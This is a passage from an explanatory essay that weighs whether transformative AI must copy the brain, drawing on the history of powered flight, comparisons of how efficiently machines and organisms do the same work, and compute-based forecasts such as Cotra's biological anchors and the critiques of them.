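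Kokotajlo acknowledges weaknesses in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many early engines. For many of the steam engines, the graph uses the weight of the whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that the engine made up half of it. The value for birds comes from a single species, but he thinks the graph would look much the same if the average bird's muscles were twice or half as powerful for their weight.

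An error of a factor of two matters more when the forecast needs to be precise. According to Chanute's 1901 figures, the weight per horsepower of the lightest engines had been halving roughly every seven years, so such an error would move the crossing point by about seven years. A forecast of the decade might still be right, but the optimist in Kokotajlo's essay expects the remaining details to take no "more than a few years".

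The history of flight also suggests that balance and steering remained obstacles after engines were powerful enough. In his 1901 lecture, Wright cited an 8,000-pound machine, evidently Maxim's, that could lift itself off the ground but had failed because nobody could balance or steer it. That machine had one horsepower for every 22 pounds, compared with one for every 62 in the Flyer. Maxim therefore had nearly three times as much power for the weight of his machine, nine years before the Wrights flew.

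Langley's engine is an even clearer case. Stephen Balzer, a New York car builder, made the original version, which never ran for more than a few minutes. Langley's assistant, Charles Manly, rebuilt it so that it could run for up to ten hours. According to Google Arts & Culture, it weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, and no engine had a better power-to-weight ratio until 1906. Wright had mentioned in 1901 that several builders were making motors of 9 pounds per horsepower, so Manly's engine produced almost four times as much power for its weight. Even with this engine, Langley's aircraft crashed nine days before the Wrights flew.

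Hobbs recounts in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* that the Wrights left the engine until last. They used gravity for power while they worked on control, and began to design an engine only shortly before Christmas 1902. They had written to manufacturers for one, but they hardly waited for the answers before building their own with the help of their only employee, Charles Taylor. They wanted only 8 horsepower, though Hobbs notes that even this was considerably better for the engine's weight than the average of the time.

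That last detail supports Kokotajlo. A small workshop could build a good enough engine within a year because engines in general had improved so much; thirty years earlier, it could not have done so. Kokotajlo claims that more power makes it easier to find a design that works, not that it makes every design work. He says Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with an engine a hundred times more powerful.

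But the design he imagines is a poor example. It is a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip, a small propeller for steering and a low centre of gravity, which does not keep it upright because the rotors' thrust tilts with the craft. An enormously powerful engine could have carried larger tails and sturdier frames, but the inventor would still have had to work out how to balance the craft.

The trend in engines explains very well why nobody flew an aeroplane in 1850, but it is much less help in explaining why the first one flew in 1903 and not 1894. Shah writes that one could have made decent predictions of flight just from the ratio of power to weight, and this is true to within about a decade. One case is not enough to expect the same precision for AI. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence that transformative AI will arrive when networks match the brain in size and training. He would like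 someone to study many attempts to build a counterpart to something in nature, and says the evidence would become strong if flight turned out to be typical.

### No theory of intelligence

The comparison with engines assumes that size and training time are the key variables for AI, as power and weight were for flight. Kokotajlo acknowledges in a footnote that he never argued for this, or even explained what he meant by "key variables". For flight, the equation for power gives the thrust that a machine of a given weight and shape needs. Cayley could roughly estimate it in 1809, long before anyone had a suitable engine. There is no comparable equation for how large a network must be to run a company or design a drug. Researchers want a theory of intelligence that holds for both brains and machines, but they have "a muddle of details", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The human brain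 may not be such a great model for designing artificial intelligence* (2020).

The best reply is that engineers can rely on regularities they have measured without a theory to explain them. The Wrights designed their wings from tables of measurements. Kokotajlo points to plentiful evidence that neural networks improve as they grow. If performance rises steadily with size and training, a forecaster can extend the trend.

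This answers only part of the objection. The Wrights' tables gave them the quantities they needed, lift and drag, whereas trends in AI usually concern text-prediction error or test scores, and someone still has to judge what score a transformative system would get. Knowing the right variables also doesn't guarantee a quick result. Physicists have known since the 1950s that a fusion reactor has to keep its fuel hot and dense enough for long enough, but still no fusion plant sells electricity.

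The lack of a theory therefore weakens the forecast Kokotajlo draws from the graph, but not the argument about evolution, which would hold whatever the key variables were. Without a theory, sceptics will also find it hard to prove that a particular feature of the brain is necessary.

### Aiming for human level

Zador and colleagues, a group of 27 that includes the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, object to the common saying that engineers do not study birds to build better planes. They reply that the pioneers of aviation did study birds, and that some engineers still do. Their more fundamental objection is that aviation and AI have different goals. Nobody in aviation is trying to reach "bird-level" flight, whereas reaching or exceeding human-level intelligence is a major goal of AI. An engineer who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be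 wise to study closely how birds do it.

This objection is sound for human-level AI. The wider the range of tasks a machine must do as well as a person, the less its designers can choose tasks that suit it, and the more likely they are to need something the brain has. This is a good reason to look to the brain for ideas, but it does not show that only the brain's mechanisms would work.

Building transformative AI is a different goal from copying the brain. Alexey Guzey illustrates the difference in a parody of AI scepticism, *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* (2022). Its narrator argues that birds are the only known "general flight" machines and that human machines are hopelessly specialised. The narrator says that no plane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or pushed rivals' eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can, and that hummingbirds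 stay steady in winds that would wreck any aircraft. The narrator also assures pigeons that their work carrying messages is safe for decades, advises birds to invest in their children's education, and concludes that planes will not fundamentally change war, business or travel.

Some of the essay's details are unreliable. Guzey warns that GPT-3 wrote parts of it and may have introduced errors, and hummingbirds certainly flap more than three times per second. The joke still works because the main comparisons are fair and the conclusion is absurd. Aeroplanes changed war and travel by doing a few things very well, such as carrying heavy loads quickly over long distances. They didn't need to match birds' other abilities, like throwing goats.

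The parody does not show that AI will do the same. Readers already know which abilities mattered for aviation, but they have to argue about which ones matter for AI. Zador and colleagues expect AI to transform society and the economy over the coming decades, but they believe it has to become more human-like to reach its potential. They think most of the work is in matching the perception and movement of animals, and that the remaining step to human-level intelligence is much smaller. They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam in a way indistinguishable from a real beaver's.

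Events since 2022 count against that order of work, at least for abstract subjects. OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra can solve very hard mathematics problems, and the company did not have to build a machine with a beaver's skills first. If progress in mathematics and programming is enough to speed up research dramatically, AI could be transformative without the skills of an animal. But research may turn out to depend on laboratory and factory work that only a skilled body can do, in which case Zador and colleagues will have been closer to the truth.

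### Measuring the wrong thing

George describes a cartoon in which a flight researcher takes no inspiration from birds. The researcher writes down a mathematical objective for flight, optimises it and ends up with a catapult. George grants that catapults are extremely useful, and in some cases better than flying. But he thinks that someone who wants real flight would do well to notice how a catapult differs from a bird, and that researchers who want AGI should likewise notice how deep learning differs from human intelligence.

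His example from AI is a program that learned to play the video game *Breakout*, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Its developers reported that it played at a human level. When George and his colleagues changed details such as the brightness of the screen, which would not trouble a human player, the program's performance collapsed. He proposes using the term "human-level" only for performance on tests that require learning from few examples, coping with conditions unlike those of training, and handling new questions or tasks.

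This is good advice about tests, but an engineer could follow it without copying anything from the brain. The researcher in the cartoon went wrong by choosing an objective that a thrown stone can satisfy. A better objective, such as staying up and turning on command, would have ruled out the catapult, and the Wrights met it using propellers and a vertical rudder, which no bird has. Looking at birds is still a good way to find out what an objective has left out. Comparing AI programs with people can help in the same way. When a program fails where a person would not, its developers learn that their test was too narrow, even if they then fix the fault with a method not taken from biology.

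George also finds it ironic that people cite the fixed wings of aeroplanes as a reason to ignore biology, because the idea of flight without flapping came from watching eagles soar. Soaring birds did show that a wing can stay up without beating, and Cayley drew on the example of the gliding rook. But a soaring bird gets its energy from rising air, so inventors still needed an engine and a propeller to fly level in still air without flapping.

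George responds more directly to Kokotajlo's idea that engineers could search for missing features as evolution did. Evolution worked with proteins and cells, which already obeyed the physics of the world that animals had to survive in, so assumptions about that world were built into the material. George argues that a search without these assumptions would be much harder and possibly infeasible. However, engineers can also start with assumptions about the world. They can take networks that already work and train them on pictures of the world and on what people have written about it, which carry many assumptions of their own.

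### Flying to the Moon

Rodney Brooks accepts the comparison with flight but draws the opposite conclusion. *An Analogy For The State Of AI* compares the early decades of AI to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. Brooks expects the result to transform the world as aeroplanes did, but in his analogy human-level intelligence is on the Moon. Aeroplanes cannot get there however much they improve, because the journey takes rockets, which work on different principles.

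Brooks adds that nobody knows how hard it will be to reach human-level AI. He thinks people who predict it today are in the same position as people two hundred years ago, who could not have worked out whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon. The answer depended partly on the Earth's size, because at a fixed density, a planet's surface gravity grows in proportion to its diameter. If the Earth were twice as wide, today's chemical rockets probably couldn't put people into orbit, and if it were four times as wide, chemical rockets might never be enough.

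Brooks admits that he started with his beliefs and then looked for an analogy that fitted them. The analogy explains his view clearly but gives little independent reason to hold it. He is also uncertain how deep the gravity well is. If nobody knows, it could be shallow, so he needs another reason for his confidence that human-level AI will remain out of reach for "a long, long time".

A commenter on the essay objected that only empty space lies between the Earth and the Moon, while many useful machines and fragments of minds lie between present AI and human-level AI. The commenter suggested comparing AI with organic chemistry. People once believed that only a vital force could produce the substances of living things, but chemists then learned to make them one after another. By this analogy, engineers could approach human-level AI gradually and would learn something at every stage.

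Brooks's argument also lacks a specific limit on present AI methods, like the limit that stops wings, but not rockets, from working in space. A wing's lift is proportional to the density of the air, so without air there is no lift, however good the wing or the engine. That is why people can be certain that no aeroplane will reach the Moon. To be equally certain about AI, a sceptic would have to name something that present methods depend on and that will run out before they reach human level. Training data is one candidate. Such a claim would have the form that Kokotajlo asks for, and people could test it.

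## How machines compare with organisms at other tasks

Flight is one example and may not be typical. Whether we can learn anything about AI from it depends on which similarities between flying and thinking matter, and on how other machines compare with organisms that do the same tasks.

### How to judge an argument by analogy

An argument by analogy starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the usual terms. The known similarities are the positive analogy, the known differences are the negative analogy, and the features of the familiar case that nobody has yet checked in the new one are the neutral analogy.

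The positive analogy between flying and thinking is that animals did both long before machines, and people watched them for centuries without understanding how they did it. Part of the negative analogy is that the Wrights could measure lift in a wind tunnel, while there is no agreed measure of intelligence. Part of the neutral analogy is the important question of whether engineers can divide intelligence among separate parts, as Cayley separated lift from propulsion.

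Counting similarities is a poor way to judge an argument by analogy, because some similarities are irrelevant and others count against the conclusion. For example, microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars was warmer 3.5 billion years ago, and so less like Antarctica than it is today. But cold makes life harder, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars.

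The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 that, in an argument by analogy, the known similarities must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the two cases must not differ in anything essential to that relation. Her first condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points, but his prediction was still reasonable.

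Paul Bartha's 2010 account allows for such cases. He requires a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the inferred feature. The connection can be a cause, a statistical pattern or a mathematical proof. There must also be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference between the two cases.

Aeroplanes can fly without flapping because a fixed wing and a propeller can supply the forces that flight requires. The age and mystery of bird flight are irrelevant to this explanation. By Bartha's standard, the analogy therefore extends to AI only as far as thinking also consists of functions that different mechanisms can perform. This is clearly true of some functions, such as storing facts or doing arithmetic, but it is an open question for general intelligence.

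The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes between showing that an idea deserves investigation and showing that it is probable. The example of flight gives reason to investigate the idea that AI need not copy the brain, but showing that the idea is probable would take more cases.

### Two animals and ten aircraft

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collected figures on how efficiently animals and aircraft fly (AI Impacts, 2020). It compared them by mass times distance, divided by the energy used, so a flyer that scores 1 moves one kilogram one metre per joule.

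The group chose its examples informally. It began with the Boeing 747-400, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly, and found their scores surprisingly similar. It then looked for machines that might be especially efficient, including a pedal-powered aircraft that crossed the English Channel. It also added several other planes "for reasons that are now obscure". In 2022 it added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar aircraft, because its efficiency stood out.

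The relation between weight, drag and lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) that gave the Flyer's power also provides a check on these figures. If a fraction η of the energy in the fuel becomes useful work against drag, carrying a mass m over a distance d takes

E = m·g·d ÷ (η · L/D)

and the score is therefore

m·d ÷ E = η · (L/D) ÷ g

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. UBC's *Air Transport*, a physics page from the University of British Columbia, gives the 747 a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and engines that are one-third efficient. These values give a score of 0.58, very close to the 0.61 in the AI Impacts table.

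Multiplying any score by g shows what the lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency would have to be.

| Flyer | Score (kg·m/J) | Lift-to-drag ratio × efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.4 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.1 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 6.0 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 22 |
| Airbus Zephyr S | 111.7 | 1,100 |

The Zephyr's score is impossible for an aircraft flying on its own stored energy. Even with no losses, it would need a lift-to-drag ratio of about 1,100, and the best gliders reach about 70. The score is wrong because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) divides a flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery, although the aircraft's solar panels power it by day and recharge the battery for the night.

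The same page lists the August 2022 flight as lasting 26 days. But Airbus (2018) reported the 26-day flight in 2018, and a US Army statement quoted on the AI Impacts page gives 1,500 hours, or about 62 days, for the 2022 flight. If the Zephyr emptied its battery on each of 62 nights and used the same amount of energy during the day, its score would be about 0.9. This rough correction puts the Zephyr close to the 747.

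The albatross's score is also too high for muscle power alone to explain. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of the energy it uses into work, so the bird would need a lift-to-drag ratio of nearly 90 to reach that score, and an albatross has about 20. Fernandez (2020), in *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, estimated that the bird uses 50 watts while travelling over the sea at 12 metres per second. At that speed, a 9-kilogram bird with a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 would need over 50 watts just to overcome drag, and its muscles would have to use about 200 watts to supply that power.

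The wind evidently accounts for most of the difference. Albatrosses gain energy from differences in wind speed at different heights and from air rising over waves. *How Giant Birds Can Fly Nearly 10,000 Miles in One Go* (Bloudoff-Indelicato, 2013) reports that they would burn about half their body mass as fuel if they flew only by flapping.

AI Impacts says that it left out energy from the sun and wind. Its comparison therefore cannot support its conclusion that "engineers beat evolution" on this measure, which it based on the Zephyr scoring far above the albatross. Before the Zephyr was in the table, *Flights of wonder*, a post announcing the results, concluded the opposite: "Evolution mostly won." That conclusion was no better supported, because it depended on the uncounted energy that the albatross gets from the wind.

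On muscle power alone, an albatross would score about 0.5, so large birds and modern airliners are roughly equal. The Wright Flyer scored less than a tenth as much. Engineers therefore achieved flight long before they matched the efficiency of birds.

AI Impacts also compared distance per unit of energy without counting mass. By this measure, the butterfly travels about 200 times as far as the Zephyr. Once the Zephyr's figure is corrected, the best machine is a model aircraft that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel, and the butterfly travels about 10,000 times as far. But the table's figures imply that the model weighed some 6,000 times as much as the butterfly, so most of that advantage comes from the butterfly's small size. AI Impacts wanted to include tiny drones but found no data on them.

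### Wings that are good enough

Evolution does not always find the best design either. In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the wing outlines of 1,139 bird species with a grid of about 500 computer-generated shapes. They scored the generated shapes on four measures related to manoeuvrability, agility, the energy needed for travel, and the trade-off between lift and drag at the wingtip. They then checked how close real birds' wings came to the best shapes for their style of flight.

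Hummingbirds, penguins and birds that catch insects in the air came close to optimal wing shapes. Many others, especially perching birds, fell short on every measure and combination the team tried. Even albatrosses and other ocean soarers had wings only 65% similar to the best shape for energy-efficient travel. Benton Walters, the lead author, said in the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* that for many birds "good enough is good enough". In *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on 298 forewings of wasps, bees, ants and sawflies, and found that they clustered among shapes with only moderate performance.

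A wing that scores poorly on one measure may be a good compromise among several, so these results do not show that birds fly badly. The bird study also left out body size and used flat outlines of fully spread wings, which a bird holds for only a small part of each wingbeat. The best shape for energy-efficient travel was among the longest and narrowest in the grid, but an albatross with such wings might struggle to take off and land at its nest.

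An engineer who needs only one of a wing's functions can make different trade-offs. The same may be true of brains, so a brain's performance need not be an upper limit for machines.

### Organs and devices

One informal comparison, with no named author, covers machines other than aircraft. By its estimate, human-made devices typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts to do the same work.

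| Machine | Biological counterpart | Estimated performance of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidneys | 100 to 1,000 times worse for energy |
| Artificial heart | Heart | 10 to 100 times worse for energy |
| Camera sensor | Eye | About 1,000 times worse for its power |
| Nvidia V100 chip (2017) | Brain | 10 to 100 times worse for energy |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Up to 10 times better at capturing energy, but about 10,000 times slower to repay its cost |

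Some of these figures are little more than guesses. A dialysis machine draws two to three kilowatts for about ten hours a week, which averages about 170 watts. The estimate of half a watt for the kidneys is based on their share of the body's mass, about 0.5%. But kidneys are unusually active and account for about 8% of a resting body's energy use. They therefore need about 6 watts, which reduces the gap to a factor of about 30. However, the machine does less with its energy, because it filters blood but does not make the hormones that kidneys make.

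The figure for solar panels depends on converting money into energy. The comparison assumes that a panel costs one dollar per watt and that electricity costs five cents per kilowatt-hour, so it takes about 4,000 days for a panel to pay for itself, while the fastest-growing water plants double in half a day. But the price of a panel also covers wages, land and profit, none of which a plant pays for. The same problem affects the comparison's claim that machines cost a further 100 to 10,000 times as much to manufacture.

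The figure for chips is out of date. The comparison uses 50 trillion floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) per second for the V100, about 40% of the chip's rated maximum, at 300 watts. For the brain, it uses up to 1,000 trillion operations per second, a very uncertain estimate, at 20 watts. This makes the brain 300 times as efficient. The comparison then reduces the gap to a factor of 10 to 100, partly because the brain probably needs less precise arithmetic.

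Nvidia's B200, announced in 2024, has a rated maximum of about 2,250 trillion operations per second at the same precision and draws 1,000 watts. If it also achieves 40% of its maximum, the unadjusted gap falls from 300-fold to about 55-fold. With the comparison's lower estimate for the brain, 100 trillion operations per second, the gap is about 6-fold.

Even a large gap in efficiency may not matter much. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a dialysis patient costs about $75 a year, which is trivial compared with the value of staying alive. A machine that did a person's mental work using 100 times as much electrical power as the brain would draw two kilowatts. At that price, its electricity would cost ten cents an hour, though the chips would cost more than that.

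### Work that only organisms do

Engineers have not matched every organ. The liver makes proteins that clot the blood, stores sugar, produces bile and breaks down drugs and poisons. Machines can temporarily do part of the work of removing poisons, but a patient whose liver has failed permanently needs a transplant. The liver is hard to replace partly because it does so many things, and researchers may not understand several of them well enough to reproduce them.

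Organisms also outperform machines at self-reproduction. Given sugar and a few salts, a bacterium can build a complete copy of itself in less than an hour. No machine can do anything similar with raw materials. The biochemist William Reville notes in *A natural challenge to human designs* (The Irish Times) that organisms keep replacing the substances they are made of, whereas machines wear out.

In other cases, industry uses the biological mechanism itself, which can make sense when a cell already does the job cheaply. Chemists had made insulin without living cells by the mid-1960s, so cells were not physically necessary. But the process was far too laborious to supply patients, who continued to rely on insulin from pigs and cattle. Since the 1980s, manufacturers have produced human insulin by putting the gene for it into bacteria or yeast.

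Engineers also use mechanisms that organisms never developed, or barely did. Reville, drawing on Steven Vogel's book *Cats' Paws and Catapults*, lists wheels with axles, metal frames and long ropes twisted from short fibres. Most engines, including the one in the Wrights' first powered aeroplane, run on a temperature difference. Muscles cannot, because a body has nearly the same temperature throughout.

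The argument about AI therefore depends partly on whether intelligence is more like lift, a single force that many shapes can produce, or more like the work of the liver, which does many different jobs. A replacement liver that omits one of these jobs may not meet the patient's needs. Human-level AI is closer to a complete artificial liver, because it must do nearly everything a capable person can do. Transformative AI could be more like a dialysis machine, which performs one essential function of the kidneys but not the others.

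### Which examples people choose

People who say that AI need not copy the brain usually cite aeroplanes, because aeroplanes worked. Someone who started with artificial livers would get a very different impression. Suppose engineers had tried to match organisms at thirty tasks and had succeeded at ten by copying the biological mechanism, succeeded at ten by other means, and failed at ten. An essay could cite ten true examples of success without copying biology and still mislead readers about what usually happens.

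Existing comparisons also leave out machines that nobody built. An artificial organ that needed 100 times the energy of the natural one would often be useless inside a patient, so companies have little reason to develop it. The devices that reach the market are therefore likely to be those for which the gap was small or did not matter. The Zephyr was a selected example too, since AI Impacts added it because its figure was so high, and an unusually high figure is more likely than others to contain a mistake.

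The opposite error is to treat unfinished work as proof of failure, as the New York Times did with flight in 1903. We cannot infer from the lack of a complete artificial liver today whether engineers will need ten years or two hundred to build one.

A fairer test would choose the tasks before looking at the results. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* proposes such a test and lists 32 candidate tasks, including swimming, detecting light, pumping blood and the work of the liver. For each task, the researchers would record how long engineers took to get from half of evolution's performance to equal performance, and then to double. They would also ask how closely the first machine to match the organism resembled its design, the question most relevant to whether AI must copy the brain. The page describes the project as unfinished and gives no results.

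## Using the brain to estimate how much computation AI needs

Some forecasters estimate how much computation the brain performs and ask when computers will be able to do as much. They take a number from biology rather than a mechanism, as Kokotajlo did when he used the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle for his graph of engines. Someone can expect AI to need about as much arithmetic as a brain even if they believe it needs neither spikes nor synapses.

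These estimates count floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP is a total, like the distance a car travels, and FLOP/s is a rate, like the car's speed.

### Moravec's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, whose computations researchers understood best, and estimated that the whole brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second. He then extended the trend in computing power and concluded that supercomputers would reach that speed in about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive at the same time. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), a critique written as imaginary conversations, gives these figures.

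Supercomputers reached Moravec's estimate in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. He had estimated the computation needed to run a mind but left out training. Training a neural network takes far more computation than running it. In Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that training GPT-3 on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens to hundreds of years. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, points out that the omission was harder to see in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program, perhaps adjusted a few values, and ran it.

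### How fast the brain computes

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, published a more thorough estimate by its analyst Joe Carlsmith in 2020. As Astral Codex Ten reports, Carlsmith concluded that the brain probably performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, partly because most experts gave figures in that range. A simple calculation leads to the middle of it:

10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

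This figure describes how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the same work as the brain, which does not itself add and multiply floating-point numbers. Every factor in the estimate is uncertain. If only 10¹³ spikes reach synapses each second and each takes one FLOP to imitate, the result is 10¹³ FLOP per second, the bottom of the range. If 10¹⁵ spikes reach them and each takes 100 FLOP, the result is 10¹⁷, the top. The number of FLOP per spike depends on how much of the processing inside a neuron matters, which would have to be determined by experiments on neurons.

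### A lifetime of learning

Multiplying the brain's rate by the length of a life gives a total that one can compare with the training of an AI system:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Stopping at 18 years would give 6 × 10²³ FLOP, but the difference is trivial because the rate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

Companies seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders estimate it from the chips, the training time and the amount of data. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Newer models may have used more. The table expresses these totals in human lifetimes and also includes GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

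| Assumed rate of the brain | FLOP in one lifetime | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² | 30 lifetimes | 2,000 lifetimes | 50,000 lifetimes |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ | 0.3 | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 10²⁶ | 0.003 | 0.2 | 5 |

GPT-4's training therefore used between 0.2 and 2,000 human lifetimes' worth of computation. Grok 4's training used more than one lifetime's worth, even at the top of Carlsmith's range.

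The comparison is very different if we count connections. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, or parameters. Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion. A brain with 10¹⁵ synapses has about a thousand times as many connections as Kimi K2.

Networks this small can still use more computation than a brain because chips use each weight much more often than the brain uses each synapse. On Carlsmith's figures, a synapse passes on a spike about once a second, whereas a data centre can apply the same weight to hundreds or thousands of tokens in that time. AI can therefore reach the brain's level of computation long before its networks are as large as the brain.

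### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used such comparisons to forecast transformative AI. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods, and when somebody would be able to afford it. She used several biological quantities, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how plausible she found it. The figures below come from the 2022 review in Astral Codex Ten.

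| Anchor | What it assumes | Training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | AI learns from as much computation as a growing person | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network gets feedback within minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The feedback takes hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The feedback takes years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
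| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in animals' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The weights add up to 90%, which leaves 10% for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

For the neural-network anchors, Cotra assumed that a human-level system would run at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's central figure, because natural devices often outperform artificial ones. She converted this rate into about 10¹⁵ parameters and used measured trends to estimate how much training such a network would need. The estimate depends on the horizon, which is the time it takes to find out whether an action worked. This may be a second for someone playing a slot machine or ten years for someone founding a company.

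The short-horizon figure is a million times the lifetime figure. A factor of ten comes from the faster rate of computation, and the rest comes from more experience. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, 10³⁰ FLOP would take 10¹⁴ seconds, which is about three million years, or 100,000 of the 32-year lifetimes used above. The anchor therefore assumes that AI will continue to learn much less than a person does from the same amount of experience.

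The genome anchor is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes that build brains, rather than through possible brains directly. The human genome holds only about 750 million bytes. Each genome needs a long horizon, however, because an animal has to grow up and live before natural selection can act on its genome.

The evolution anchor multiplies three rough numbers:

10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁰ animals × 10⁵ FLOP/s per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP

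The calculation treats every animal as a nematode, a tiny worm, because nematodes are so numerous that the others hardly affect the total.

### From computation to a date

In 2020 one dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a training run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost 10¹⁶ dollars, or ten quadrillion. Cotra expected three trends to make such a run affordable. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. The largest training budget would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of national income.

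A simplified calculation shows how these trends combine. Let t be the number of years after 2020, and let algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years. For the 10³³ anchors, in dollars,

cost = 10¹⁶ ÷ 2^(0.8t)

budget = 10⁹ × 2^((t − 5)/2)

The two are equal when t is about 20, which means that somebody could afford the training run in 2040, for roughly $170 billion.

Cotra's own median was 2052, with a 10% chance by 2031 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median is later than 2040 partly because she allowed for wide uncertainty around each anchor. Anchors of 10³³ FLOP or less have only 65% of the weight, so the overall probability cannot reach 50% until most of the higher compute requirements within their ranges are affordable too.

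### Does equal computation mean equal ability?

Yudkowsky objects to the whole method. He compares it to predicting that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, as the brain does. That prediction is plainly absurd to people because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how brains and future AI systems use computation, but Yudkowsky expects the difference to be just as great. He therefore thinks that knowing when computers will match the brain's total computation is almost no help in predicting when AI will match human abilities.

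Alexander illustrates a similar worry with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space. The scientist estimates the Moon's size, extends the trend in the length of ships, and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year ships become as large as the Moon. Alexander chooses figures that make the answer exactly 2052.

In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy at the time, said he would take an analysis of watts seriously if AI steadily improved as it used more power and there were no better measure. He thought computation did have this relationship with performance. This answers the parody well, because longer ships never got closer to space, whereas networks trained with more computation did become more capable. But his reply shows only that computation matters, not that AI becomes human-level when it uses as much computation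 as the brain.

Yudkowsky also argues that the more AI's makers know, the less computation it needs. With no understanding at all, they might have to repeat something like evolution. With more, they could approach the amount of computation a single brain uses, and he expects that a sufficiently good design would need even less. He sees no way to plot either the makers' knowledge or the computation required on a graph.

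Cotra had partly anticipated this in her report. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (Karnofsky, 2021) quotes her argument that by the time her route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well have taken it or a cheaper one. An unforeseen discovery would then make AI arrive earlier, so her date is a loose upper limit. She still treated it as a central estimate because other obstacles could cause delay. In the short term, for example, developers might lack suitable data or need time to test systems and meet regulations.

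The upper limit holds only if a brain-sized network trained in this way would work, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up and trained with 2021 methods, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against his guess. But developers also changed how they train models and let them work for longer on each answer, so the gains may not come from scaling alone.

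He also found the date suspicious because Cotra's median was 32 years away, and the writer Charles Platt had joked that people always expect strong AI in thirty years. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit this pattern only loosely, and that "a few decades" may have been a reasonable answer for several decades. He considers Moravec's forecast impressive, since most people in 1988 thought such AI was far off.

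### What the 2026 reassessments found

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander concludes that most of Cotra's model has held up but that her median is probably about twenty years too late. He thinks she was nearly right about spending and the price of computation. Her main mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when Epoch's figures imply a 200% gain, or a tripling.

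Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 study of image-recognition programs by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 a network could match AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, with 44 times less training computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot measure their progress on it directly.

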